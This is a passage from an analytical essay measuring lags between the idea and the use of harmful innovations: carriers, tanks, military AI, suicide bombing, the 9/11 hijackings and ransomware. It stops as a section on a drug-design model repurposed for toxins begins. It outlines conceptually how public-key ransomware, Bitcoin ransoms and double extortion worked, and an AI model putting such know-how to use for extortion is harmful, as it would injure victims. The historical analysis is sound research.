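Britain, Japan and the United States all had carriers in the 1920s, but only Japan and the United States built striking forces around them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a general theory of such differences. He argues that whether an actor takes up a military innovation depends on its *adoption capacity*, meaning whether it has enough money to buy or build the equipment and an organisation flexible enough to change how it recruits, trains and fights.

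Innovations differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) explains how to judge both. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology has a commercial market, because commercial technologies usually spread faster. The organisational change required depends on how far the innovation disrupts what a force considers its main task and whether it threatens the status of the people in charge, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

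The theory predicts who will adopt an innovation as well as how fast it will spread. In an interview with the American think tank CNAS, *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), Horowitz said that expensive innovations tend to favour those who are already rich. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation tend to hurt established powers, whose routines suit the old way of fighting, and to help newer, more nimble ones. Horowitz gives the German campaign in France as an example, and extends the theory to terrorist groups that took up suicide bombing. If an innovation demands a great deal of both money and reorganisation, the theory predicts that few will adopt it and that it will spread slowly.

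Carriers demand a great deal of both. According to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz distinguishes owning a carrier from being able to fight with one, and finds that after the Second World War more countries acquired carriers than learned to fight with them. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. China had been working on it for two decades by 2018 and was only beginning to become competent. Most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Everyone had seen by 1945 what carriers could do, so a lack of ideas about how to use them cannot explain these later delays. The evidence is limited, though, because so few countries adopted carrier warfare that Horowitz had to rely on case studies and simple descriptive statistics.

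Horowitz less convincingly attributes Britain's failure to the Royal Navy's commitment to the battleship, arguing that the United States and Japan had less invested in it and so thought more creatively. But the naval treaty of 1922 allowed the United States as much battleship tonnage as Britain, and Jones shows that American doctrine still centred on battleships when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Van Tol's explanation is also organisational, but puts more weight on who controlled the aircraft. In 1918 Britain moved its naval airmen into the new Royal Air Force, where promotion depended on belief in strategic bombing. The people who had experimented with carrier strikes left the navy, which did not control its own aircraft for most of the interwar period. The navy also had to keep several early carriers because it could not afford to replace them.

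Friedman, quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame History* (2019), warns against assuming that any competent naval officer would have thought of massed carriers and an amphibious fleet, since two other major navies did not develop both. This is a fair warning against hindsight, but, like Krepinevich's history, it does not distinguish between lacking an idea and being unable to carry it out.

Adoption-capacity theory also starts after somebody has made an innovation work, so it can explain why others are slow to copy it but not how long the first user took to do so.

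### AI and the speed of modern armies

Military delays may now be much shorter. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that armed forces are taking up AI much faster than firms. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for this exception in their account of slow adoption. Sullivan attributes the difference to incentives. A company that rolls out a bad tool may lose money or face lawsuits, whereas an army that falls behind may lose a war, so it has reason to adopt a tool before anyone knows how well it works. If the tool fails, taxpayers bear the cost and civilians may die. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, where a firm would typically have chosen one supplier. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon also threatens to reconsider funding for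 exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, compares this with the Cold War in *AI on the Frontline* (2025). The laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War worked, but they were slow to come into wide use because testing took years, the armed services quarrelled and doctrine changed slowly. Kreps thinks the gap between technology and use has since shrunk from years to months. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year.

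Developers update Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, within days, while units are using it in combat. In Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that its agents had smuggled close to the targets in lorries. Kreps reports that AI-assisted coordination of such drones went from prototype to battlefield within a single campaign. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken more than a year and a half to prepare. The software may have been new, but the surprise depended on getting cheap drones close to the bombers, which took much longer to arrange.

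Fielding a technology quickly is poor evidence that an army has found an effective way to use it. Britain began designing tanks in 1915 and used them in battle the next year, and France had more than 3,000 in 1940. The tank had hardly any lag if lag is measured by how soon armies fielded it.

Sullivan's argument gives another reason for caution, because if armies adopt AI for fear of falling behind, and secrecy hides the results, they will field tools that don't work about as fast as tools that do. AI systems helped the Israeli military raise the number of targets it identified in Gaza from about 50 a year to 100 a day, but Sullivan says their performance is unknown. The number of targets doesn't measure how accurate the systems' choices are or what the strikes achieve. Kreps likewise finds that adoption is moving faster than doctrine and training. In one Pacific exercise, an American soldier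 improvised a way to pair a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone. The tactic worked, but the exercise did not include the jamming an enemy would probably use.

"Military AI" is also too broad a category to have a single lag. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out that it ranges from logistics software to autonomous weapons, and that criticisms of one system often do not apply to another. Likewise, an office assistant that reaches every soldier's computer in a month shows little about how soon anyone will learn to fight with swarms of drones.

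The stronger argument for shorter lags is that fighting gives quick feedback. The US Navy learned more about running several carriers together in the two years after Midway than in the ten years before. Ukraine's developers get similar feedback every week. But this is an effect of war, and it shortened the lag for carriers long before AI.

### Dating tanks and carriers

Tanks and carriers both had more limited uses from the start, so the dates below are for using tanks to exploit a breakthrough and carriers to launch massed strikes.

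| Use | Capability date | Concept date | Use date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks that drive deep behind the front | About 1927 | 1918 | 1940 | 13 years (−9 + 22) |
| Massed carrier strikes | About 1936 | 1921 | 1941 | 5 years (−15 + 20) |

Both capability dates are approximate. By 1927 Britain had tanks fast enough to exercise as an independent mobile force. The Swordfish, the torpedo bomber that crippled battleships at Taranto, entered service in 1936. In both cases the concept came before the capability, so the first part of the lag, from capability to concept, is negative.

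Plan 1919 was arguably not yet an operational concept, because no commander could have ordered it immediately. If the concept dates instead from the German divisions of 1935, the lack of an idea could explain up to eight of the thirteen years. But Britain had tested a similar formation in 1927 and dropped it, which suggests the idea was available well before anyone built an army around it.

The strict thesis therefore fails for the broad idea in both cases. The machines were not good enough for about a decade after Fuller and Sims set out their ideas, and rather longer for carriers. After that, organisation best explains why Britain and France fell behind countries with similar equipment. Motive also matters, because some of the delay before 1940 and 1941 was simply a wait for war. A missing idea did hold back the detailed methods for fighting with several carriers at once, which the US Navy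 worked out only in 1943, after winning at Midway without them.

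## Suicide bombing and hijacked airliners

Tanks, carriers and factory motors were new machines that took time to make good enough, which explains part of each delay. Suicide bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001 needed no new technology, since dynamite dates from the 1860s and large jets had been flying for decades. They are therefore good cases for checking whether the lack of an idea can delay a harmful use on its own. The attackers were also small groups rather than armies or firms, which makes them more like the people who might misuse AI.

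### From Lebanon to some forty groups

Modern suicide bombing began in Lebanon, where Hezbollah, a Shia militant group that Iran had helped to set up, ran the first sustained campaign. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), dates the group's first suicide attack to 11 November 1982. Hezbollah's bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut on 23 October 1983 made the method famous. There had been earlier suicide attacks. Some anarchists had killed themselves in bombings around 1900, and Japanese kamikaze pilots had crashed into American ships in the Second World War.

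Other groups were slow to copy suicide bombing. By Horowitz's count, five groups (including Hezbollah) took it up in the 1980s, seven in the 1990s, and 27 between 2002 and mid-2006. Many learned from a group that already used it. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, most of them members of Hamas, and some apparently trained there with Hezbollah. A few years later Osama bin Laden sent members of al-Qaeda to learn from Hezbollah, despite the groups' religious differences. Horowitz treats the link between Hezbollah and Hamas as tentative because first-hand evidence of what they shared is lacking.

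Some of the best-known groups adopted suicide bombing late or not at all. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country never adopted it, and Fatah, the largest Palestinian faction, did so almost two decades after the attacks in Lebanon. *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), published by the American think tank FPRI, compares such groups to successful companies that are too set in their routines to change.

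After 1983, everyone in these groups must have known about the method. Horowitz writes in a footnote that before the early 1980s suicide bombing was not "in the range of the possible" because nobody had introduced it. This is close to the strict thesis, but it is hard to reconcile with the kamikaze attacks, which any group founded after 1945 could have known about. The bombings in Lebanon showed that a small group could use the method against a powerful army. That probably changed how much other groups expected to gain from it more than whether they thought it was possible.

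### Age, flexibility and links between groups

Horowitz used the spread of suicide bombing to test his theory of adoption capacity, in which a group's ability to adopt a new method depends on its money and organisational flexibility. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to change how it recruits and trains people, persuade some of them to die, and then do without them. The theory therefore predicts that young groups will adopt it more readily than older ones, whose leaders have built their standing on other methods.

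To test this, Horowitz started with a database of 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. He kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, of which 41 had used suicide bombing. He measured flexibility by "organisational age", the number of years from a group's founding to 2006. The Provisional IRA, founded in 1969, scored 37, and Hamas, founded in 1988, scored 18. The simplest of his statistical models is:

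log(odds of adoption) = −0.407 − 0.066 × organisational age

Each additional year of a group's age lowers its odds of having adopted suicide bombing by about 6 per cent. The formula gives a group founded in 2001 a 32 per cent chance of having adopted it, against 11 per cent for one founded in 1981. Age still mattered when Horowitz accounted for groups' motives, where they operated and whether they had links to al-Qaeda. Groups with those links or a religious motive were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. A nationalist motive made no significant difference, which counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's theory that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing.

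Horowitz found that a group's age had a significant effect on its chance of adopting suicide bombing among religious groups, but not among non-religious ones. For religious groups, the estimated chance was 50 to 60 per cent in the first five years, 27 per cent by year 15 and less than 1 per cent by year 51. For non-religious groups, it was at most 7.5 per cent in the first five years. Horowitz suggests that religious ties helped groups pass on practical knowledge. But 69 of the 75 religious groups in the data were Islamic, and none of the other six adopted the method, so it isn't possible to tell from the data whether religion in general has this effect. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, a non-religious group, carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, more than any other group.

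### Could not, or did not want to?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli re-examined the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it did not support Horowitz's theory. Horowitz defended the theory in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli replied point by point in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). They disagree about how to measure flexibility and whether every group wanted to use suicide bombing.

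Horowitz's measure of a group's age keeps counting after the group breaks up. A group that formed in 1983 and broke up a year later scores 23, although it had little time to become inflexible. Also, 18 of the 41 adopters formed after 11 September 2001, when suicide bombing was already well known, and they may have adopted it because of when and why they formed rather than because they were flexible. Horowitz replied that the important distinction is whether a group formed before or after the method appeared, and he ran new tests that left out groups that had disbanded before 1987. His reply is a reasonable defence of the contrast between the IRA and Hamas, but it does not explain why a group founded in 1985 should be less flexible than one founded in 2003, as his measure implies.

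Gilli and Gilli preferred to measure flexibility by size, because the management research behind the theory often finds that large firms struggle with radical innovations. Horowitz had written that size might matter but that he lacked the data to test it. Gilli and Gilli sorted groups into four size bands, from under a hundred members to over ten thousand, and found that larger groups were no less likely to adopt suicide bombing, and in some tests more likely. Horowitz objected that his theory gives no reason to expect size to matter, and that the bands are too broad, since one runs from 100 members to 1,000. But his own tests of size gave similar results. These results at least rule out the simple view that big organisations cannot change.

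The more important disagreement is about motive. Horowitz assumed that all terrorist groups had an interest in suicide bombing because they all faced the threat of extinction. If so, any group that didn't use it must have been unable to. Gilli and Gilli argued that groups turn to suicide bombing when their enemy is too well protected for ordinary attacks. They measured protection roughly, by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Groups that faced more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. When Gilli and Gilli included this measure, Horowitz's main variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. They also found that 76.7 per cent of suicide attacks were against security or political targets, which are usually guarded.

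Horowitz answered that armoured vehicles have little to do with how well a police station is guarded, and that Hamas had bombed ordinary buses. He also pointed out that the vehicle figures stop in 2001, before about two thirds of the adoptions on his list. Gilli and Gilli had left out later years because some countries increased military spending in response to suicide attacks. Horowitz is right to doubt their measure, which is crude. But their objection to his assumption does not depend on it, because a group that does not use a method may not need it.

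According to Horowitz, the Provisional IRA judged operations partly by how safe its own members were and how few civilians died. He treats these criteria as organisational constraints, but they could equally be aims. The IRA also forced outsiders to drive car bombs by threatening their families, so it had thought of something very similar to suicide bombing but was unwilling to sacrifice its own members. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca add that it feared losing public support, which it relied on for protection from the authorities.

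For Fatah, Horowitz again stresses age and internal resistance, but another explanation is political. *Palestinian Suicide Bombing Revisited* describes an argument, which it associates with Mia Bloom, that Palestinian organisations began their own suicide attacks in 2001 because they feared losing popular trust. If that is right, their motives changed while the technology and the idea stayed the same. Culture may also matter. Braun and Genkin (2014) argue in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* that attackers are easier to recruit in collectivist societies, which put the group before the individual.

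For most of the 192 groups that never used suicide bombing, the data cannot show whether they were unable or unwilling to use it. A failed attempt would be better evidence that a group lacked the ability, and Horowitz mentions one, by the FARC guerrillas in Colombia. Neither inability nor unwillingness means that a group hadn't thought of suicide bombing, at least after 1983.

### Who thought of using airliners as weapons

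People thought of crashing a hijacked airliner into a building long before 2001. In February 1974 an American named Samuel Byck tried to hijack an airliner at Baltimore and crash it into the White House, but the plane never left the gate. In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), part of the 9/11 Commission's report, says that the hijackers most likely meant to blow it up over Paris, but may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower.

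Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 2001 attacks, told interrogators that he began thinking about attacking the United States after his nephew, Ramzi Yousef, bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. By 1995 the two men were talking about using aircraft as weapons. The 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* draws heavily on such interrogations, and warns that the Commission could not question the prisoners itself or control how others questioned them. But in 1995, before those interrogations, an accomplice of Yousef's told the Philippine police that he and Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.

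In mid-1996 Mohammed proposed to bin Laden that al-Qaeda train pilots to crash planes into buildings in the United States. Mohammed had no organisation to carry this out, and he knew that only a large one could supply the money and people it required. Bin Laden listened without much comment and was not convinced it was practical. He approved a version only in late 1998 or early 1999, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. Al-Qaeda then took more than two years to prepare.

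Al-Qaeda's leaders may not have had the idea themselves. Before al-Qaeda left Sudan in 1996, Mohammed Atef, one of bin Laden's senior commanders, reportedly studied how it might use hijackings. He rejected the usual kind, in which hijackers bargain for the release of prisoners, because al-Qaeda wanted to kill large numbers of people and had no friendly country in which to land. He considered blowing up planes in flight but not crashing them into targets. The Commission is not certain that this study existed. If it did, it is good evidence that the idea was missing, because al-Qaeda was looking for a new way to cause mass casualties and overlooked the one it later used.

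### Failure of imagination

American officials had also considered that terrorists might crash aircraft into targets, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from the main scenario, a war in Korea. In August 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration's security intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways bin Laden might attack.

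Even so, the Commission called the first of the government's four failures a failure of imagination. By imagination it meant more than having the idea. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not study how an enemy might use an aircraft as a weapon, or list the signs that someone was preparing to. The Commission believed such a study would soon have shown that the attackers' main difficulty was finding someone able to fly a large jet and willing to die. Officials might then have paid more attention to a July 2001 FBI report about possible terrorists seeking flight training, or to the arrest a month later of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school.

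The aviation analysts judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because it would give bin Laden no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners. It had been sensible to assume that earlier hijackers wanted to negotiate, but al-Qaeda had a different aim. A list of possible attacks would not have corrected this mistake about motive, because the analysts had already considered a suicide hijacking.

Hindsight may make the attack seem more predictable than it was. The Commission quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who observed that it is far easier to pick out the important signals after the event. Clarke testified that warnings of al-Qaeda threats numbered at least in the tens of thousands, and that one more theory would have been hard to notice. He also credited Tom Clancy's novels, more than intelligence reports, with alerting him to the danger from aircraft. Thinking of the attack may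 not have taken much imagination, but deciding which of many imagined attacks deserved money and attention was much harder.

### Flight 93

The plan depended on people not knowing about it. Earlier hijackers had usually wanted to bargain, so cooperating seemed safest, and airlines had trained crews to do so. Once passengers knew that the hijackers meant to crash the plane, they had little to lose by resisting.

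Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned of the World Trade Center crashes within the hour. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes* puts the first crash at 8:46 and the second at 9:03. Hijackers took over Flight 93 at 9:28. Vision's *9/11 Timeline*, which quotes the Commission, reports that people on the ground told passengers about the earlier crashes in at least five phone calls. Five calls also described a plan to fight back. The plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field shortly after ten o'clock, well short of Washington. According to CBS News, the Commission concluded that the passengers never broke into the cockpit, although some victims' families believed they had.

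People who knew about the attacks also needed time to respond. Two minutes before Flight 93 was hijacked, a dispatcher told its pilots that two aircraft had hit the World Trade Center and warned them to beware of intruders. The pilots were puzzled and asked for confirmation. On United Flight 175, the second plane to hit the World Trade Center, one passenger phoned his mother at about nine o'clock to say that others were thinking of storming the cockpit. Another told his father that he thought the hijackers might fly into a building. These passengers had worked out what was happening but had only a few minutes left, whereas those on Flight 93 had about half an hour.

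One flight can't show how quickly such knowledge would usually defeat an attack, but it does show why a method can become far less useful to attackers once it is public. By 2004 suicide bombing was widely known, yet more groups were adopting it than ever, because it does not depend on victims misunderstanding what the attacker wants. When a method does depend on that misunderstanding, defenders may learn from the first success faster than imitators do.

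### Why most groups copy

Adam Dolnik, in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007), describes most terrorist groups as conservative in their choice of tactics and weapons. When they change, they usually do so in small steps. Dunford (2018), in *Membership Diversity and Tactical Adaptation Within Violent Non-State Organizations*, observes that some groups try a growing range of tactics while others use the same ones throughout their existence. Major innovation appears to be rare. Of the 233 groups in Horowitz's data, Hezbollah established modern suicide bombing, 40 others adopted it, and 192 never did.

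Groups have good reasons to copy each other's methods. A group that tries something new risks members, money and secrecy on an attack that may fail, and it can seldom rehearse safely. A method that has worked elsewhere carries less risk, particularly if somebody who has used it can explain it. Groups also watch others like themselves. In *How Terrorism Spreads*, Polo (2020) argues that studies of domestic causes neglect how the tactics of similar groups elsewhere influence whether ethnic groups turn to terrorism. A War on the Rocks review of Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People* makes the related point that the spread of weapons such as dynamite mattered as much as their invention.

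Martha Crenshaw, an American political scientist, distinguishes tactical innovation, which finds a new way to reach an old aim, from strategic innovation, which starts with a new aim. The 2001 attacks were a strategic innovation. Hijackers who wanted to free prisoners had no reason to plan an attack that would kill everyone on board. Al-Qaeda wanted mass casualties and was open to unusual methods, and it was also interested in biological weapons.

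This makes a long period without innovation hard to interpret. If most groups copy because tested methods are safer, they may leave workable ideas unused for years even though they could think of them.

### Dating suicide bombing and the airliner attacks

The dates below are for effective use by a non-state group. A lower bar would put the first use of suicide bombing around 1900.

| Use | Capability date | Concept date | Use date | Lag |
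|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide bombing as a campaign | By about 1900 | By about 1900 | 1983 | More than 80 years, nearly all after the concept |
| Hijacked airliners as weapons | About 1970 | 1996 | 2001 | 31 years (26 + 5) |

For airliners, the capability date is when large jets and hijackings had both become common. The concept date is when Mohammed presented his proposal to bin Laden. Counting Byck's attempt as the concept would change the split to 4 years from capability to concept and 27 years from concept to use, but Byck had no workable way to carry out the idea.

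The strict thesis does not hold for suicide bombing. The idea was public for decades before 1983, and most groups did not adopt it even after that. Some may have been unable to reorganise, as Horowitz argues, but motive explains at least as much, especially for the IRA.

Few groups were looking for a way to use hijacked airliners as weapons in the 26 years before the idea appeared, because hardly any wanted to kill on that scale and lose their own members doing it. Mohammed had the basic idea within about two years of deciding to attack the United States, then spent longer finding an organisation to back it. If Atef's study was real, al-Qaeda lacked the idea for a time, but probably only for a few years, and an outsider with a plan was enough to supply it.

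## Ransomware, 1989 to 2019

Ransomware is software that locks people out of their computers or files until they pay the attacker. Two researchers published its central idea in 1996, so the concept is easier to date than those behind most harmful uses. Criminals began using it on a large scale seventeen years later. In 2019 gangs changed the method again, this time without any new technology.

### The AIDS Trojan

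In December 1989 somebody posted thousands of floppy disks labelled "AIDS Information" from London to computer users in Europe, Africa and Australia. The disk contained a questionnaire about the user's risk of catching AIDS, but running it also installed a *Trojan horse*, a harmful program hidden inside one that looks useful. After about 90 restarts, the program scrambled the names of the files on the hard disk. It then displayed a message telling the user to renew a software "lease" by sending $189 or $378 to a post office box in Panama.

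Solomon, Nielson and Meldrum (1989), who examined the disk that month, reported that the sender used a British computer magazine's mailing list of 7,000 readers and 3,000 names from an AIDS conference. They doubted that many people would send money to Panama, especially as the damage looked easy to undo. Jim Bates, who took the program apart for Virus Bulletin (1990), found that it changed only the names of files, not their contents. It replaced the letters of each name according to fixed tables, so Bates could write a program that restored them. *Ransomware*, a later account by the security company WatchGuard, mentions no payments except by investigators who wanted to see what would happen.

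In February 1990 the FBI arrested Joseph Popp, an American zoologist who had worked for the World Health Organization, at his parents' home in Ohio. Virus Bulletin reported that the FBI had information that he was ready to mail two million more disks. Popp said the disks were a way to raise money for AIDS research. He never stood trial because of his mental health. A stronger cipher would have made the damage permanent, but the attacker would still have had to pay for disks and postage and collect the money at an address the police could find.

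### Young and Yung's better lock

Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, solved the problem of keeping the unlocking key from analysts. With an ordinary cipher, the same key locks and unlocks a file, so an attacker who puts that key in the program gives it to anyone who takes the program apart. Public-key cryptography uses one key to lock and another to unlock. If the program contains only the locking key, analysts can study it without learning how to recover the files. Young and Yung also had the program make a fresh key for each victim, so that a victim who paid could not unlock other victims' files. They built a small working version for the Macintosh, which took 12 seconds to run, and tested it under containment.

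They said much less about how to collect the money. In their design, the program displayed the attacker's phone number, and the victim called to arrange the ransom. They noted that an attacker could extort money directly "if electronic money is implemented". For defence, they recommended backups, antivirus tools and closer control over who could use cryptographic software.

In 2017 Young and Yung recalled early reactions to their work in a second article, also called *Cryptovirology*. Some people had told them that the attack gained nothing over deleting the victim's hard drive, and others that no victim would pay. When they published a book on the subject in 2004, an expert on computer viruses wrote that it was of "little practical use" to people who seriously studied malicious software. This judgment fit the previous eight years fairly well but was a poor forecast.

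### Years of little use

A few criminals were already trying to make money by encrypting files. From about 2004, a program called GPCode encrypted victims' files, and its makers asked for $100 to $200 through e-gold, a private digital currency. Kharraz, Robertson and colleagues (2015) found in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* that one version used a single fixed key, which was fairly easy to recover. They analysed 1,359 ransomware samples from 2006 to 2014, covering 15 families (groups of related programs). Only about 5 per cent encrypted files, while 61 per cent just locked the screen. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* dates the heyday of these screen-lockers to 2007–2010.

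Criminals probably lacked more than knowledge of the better method. Few of them read conference papers, and plenty of people who wanted to extort money this way used screen-lockers, an inferior technique, as we would expect if an idea were missing. But the makers of GPCode had the idea of encrypting files for ransom, and anyone whose computer they infected could see how it worked. If other criminals had lacked only the idea, many of them should have copied it within a year or two. GPCode is an imperfect test because its keys were weak, though the remedy for weak keys had been in print since 1996.

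CryptoLocker succeeded where GPCode had not. According to *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018), it appeared in September 2013 and gave victims 72 hours to pay, after which the attackers would supposedly destroy the decryption key. Kharraz's team cites an estimate that it infected about 250,000 computers, including those of a police department that paid the ransom. New ransomware families soon followed, including CryptoWall in 2014, and by 2018 there were about 500.

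### What changed by 2013

One change was that more people were online. Young and Yung recall that in about 1995 many people had not heard of the internet, and a typical home computer connected only when its owner dialled in to check email. Popp had to post his disks, whereas later attackers could send an infected email for almost nothing. The growth of the internet probably accounts for much of the first decade of delay, but it cannot account for the last few years, because screen-lockers were already flourishing in 2007.

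Payment is a better explanation for those years. *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (Huang, Aliapoulios et al., 2018) describes how earlier gangs collected ransoms through prepaid vouchers such as MoneyPak and Ukash. Each voucher was available only in some countries, which limited how many victims could pay. The issuers also had to obey local law, and a court might make them reverse a payment or trace its recipient. Nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment, and victims in most countries could buy the currency. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2018) reports that almost every known family of ransomware demanded it by 2018. Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* adds a second requirement, a way to communicate that the police could not easily monitor. Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, had provided one since 2004.

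Two facts count against giving Bitcoin all the credit. CryptoLocker accepted several forms of payment, and Bitcoin's inventor had described the currency in 2008, five years before CryptoLocker appeared. The delay is a weaker objection than it looks, because a ransom in Bitcoin is useful only if the victim can buy coins and the criminal can sell them. Both need exchanges, which convert Bitcoin to and from ordinary money. Huang's team found that many gangs cashed out through a single exchange, BTC-e. So the missing complement was probably a working market in Bitcoin more than the currency itself.

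Ransomware operators still needed more than a way to reach victims and a Bitcoin address. In May 2017, WannaCry infected up to 300,000 victims in 150 countries. Its operators could not tell who had paid because they had given many victims the same few addresses, and they did not decrypt the files.

### Ransomware as a service

Criminals later solved such problems by dividing the work. In *ransomware as a service*, one group writes the software and runs a payment site, and other criminals, called affiliates, break into victims' computers. The affiliates pay a monthly fee or a share of each ransom. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) dates the first reports of this arrangement to 2016 and its wide adoption to 2019. The biggest such service of 2018 and early 2019 was GandCrab, according to *Different ways to cook a crab* (Mundo Alguacil and Fokker, 2019). This arrangement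 came too late to explain why ransomware took off in 2013, but it does help explain how much ransomware grew afterwards, because people who could not have written the software could now use it, and some services also supplied instructions.

In data from Oosthoek's team, 16 ransomware services took $95.7 million in total, while 71 ordinary ransomware operations took $5.5 million. The team had unusually complete records for one service, NetWalker, but the other 15 still took $69 million.

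Several teams have estimated how much victims paid by following Bitcoin transactions, which are public.

| Study | Period | Payments found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paquet-Clouston and colleagues | 2013 to mid-2017 | $12.8 million | 35 families |
| Huang and colleagues | Two years | $16 million | 10 families, about 19,750 likely victims |
| Oosthoek and colleagues | About five years to 2021 | $101 million | 87 operations, 13,497 payments |

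All three totals are too low, because researchers can follow only the addresses they know about, and both criminals and victims have reasons to hide them. Huang's team found more addresses by infecting its own computers, sending tiny payments to the addresses in the ransom notes, and tracking which other addresses' funds the criminals pooled with those payments. In 2017, Young and Yung repeated an estimate of $1 billion a year, more than a hundred times the yearly average that Huang's team could trace. Paquet-Clouston's team warns that most such estimates come from companies that sell security products and do not explain their methods. The true figure is probably in between, so these numbers are better evidence of ransomware's growth than of its size.

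### Stealing the files as well

Organisations increasingly followed Young and Yung's good advice to keep backups, and a company that could restore its own files had much less reason to pay. Gangs responded by copying sensitive files before encrypting them, then threatening to publish the copies. *Hello, won't you tell me your name?* (2025) gives this account of what security researchers call *double extortion*. Maze, a gang that published a victim's files in November 2019, is usually credited with starting the practice.

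Other gangs soon did the same. LockBit, which became one of the most widespread ransomware services, has been active since about 2019, and *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes its usual pattern as stealing data and then encrypting it. By 2022, ransomware services frequently used double extortion, according to Oosthoek's team. The practice therefore spread in under three years, and probably much faster, but counts of how many gangs had copied Maze by a given month depend on what the gangs chose to reveal.

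Gangs could move this fast because they already had nearly everything they needed: access to their victims' networks, a way to collect payment, and ordinary cloud storage for the stolen files. Some had been stealing data for years. Kharraz's team found a ransomware family that stole information in early 2012, and CryptoLocker's makers later added the same ability. Young and Yung had described data theft in 1996, but as a form of spying that worked best if the victim never noticed. Gangs did not regularly make money by telling victims about the theft until 2019.

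Still, threatening to reveal secrets is ordinary blackmail, which gangs did not have to invent. In 2015 the makers of the Chimera ransomware threatened to publish their victims' files, apparently as a bluff. Gangs also had less to gain from the threat in the early years. Families would pay to get their photographs back, but few would pay to stop strangers seeing them. A hospital or a law firm might pay a lot to keep its files private, but gangs turned to such victims only in the second half of the 2010s. Better backups then gave gangs a reason to look for another way to make victims pay. At least part of the delay was therefore due to a lack of motive.

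More recently, some gangs seem to have stopped encrypting data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates how AI might change such attacks, finds signs of a shift towards theft alone, which is easier, but calls the evidence unclear. It also cites a count of active ransomware groups that rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. More groups need not mean more ransoms, since affiliates may scatter into smaller groups when the police break up a large service, as they did with LockBit.

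### Waiting for a complement, waiting for an idea

| Use | Capability date | Concept date | Use date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by encrypting files | 1996 | 1996 | 2013 | 17 years (0 + 17) |
| Extortion by threatening to publish stolen files as well | About 2016 | 2019 | 2019 | About 3 years (3 + 0) |

Young and Yung built what they described, so the first two dates for encryption are the same. Dating the concept to Popp's disk instead would only lengthen the wait after it. The threat to publish was feasible by 2016, when a Los Angeles hospital paid $17,000 in Bitcoin to recover its systems, because gangs could by then get into organisations with valuable secrets and make them pay. Starting from CryptoLocker would double the second lag to six years. Chimera's threat to publish files it did not have was hardly a workable method, but counting it as the concept would put most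 of the delay after the idea.

The seventeen-year lag occurred because attackers lacked other things they needed, mainly a payment system that the authorities could not easily reverse and, before that, enough people online. Defenders could have used this time to prepare, since the plan was in print, the missing parts were developing in public view, and the best countermeasure, a good backup, was already known. The 2019 change came without comparable warning and got around the backups that defenders had adopted.

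A missing idea best explains the shorter lag, though gangs also had less reason to look for the idea until victims stopped paying. Of the uses considered so far, this one comes closest to fitting the strict thesis, because criminals already had the tools, and once one gang showed that the method worked, the others only had to copy it.

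## A drug-design model pointed at toxic compounds

In the earlier cases, historians had to infer from people's actions whether they had lacked an idea, but in March 2022 staff at a small American company said in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence that they had. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines, wrote "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, two experts on the misuse of science. Dual-use research can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

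### One question from a conference

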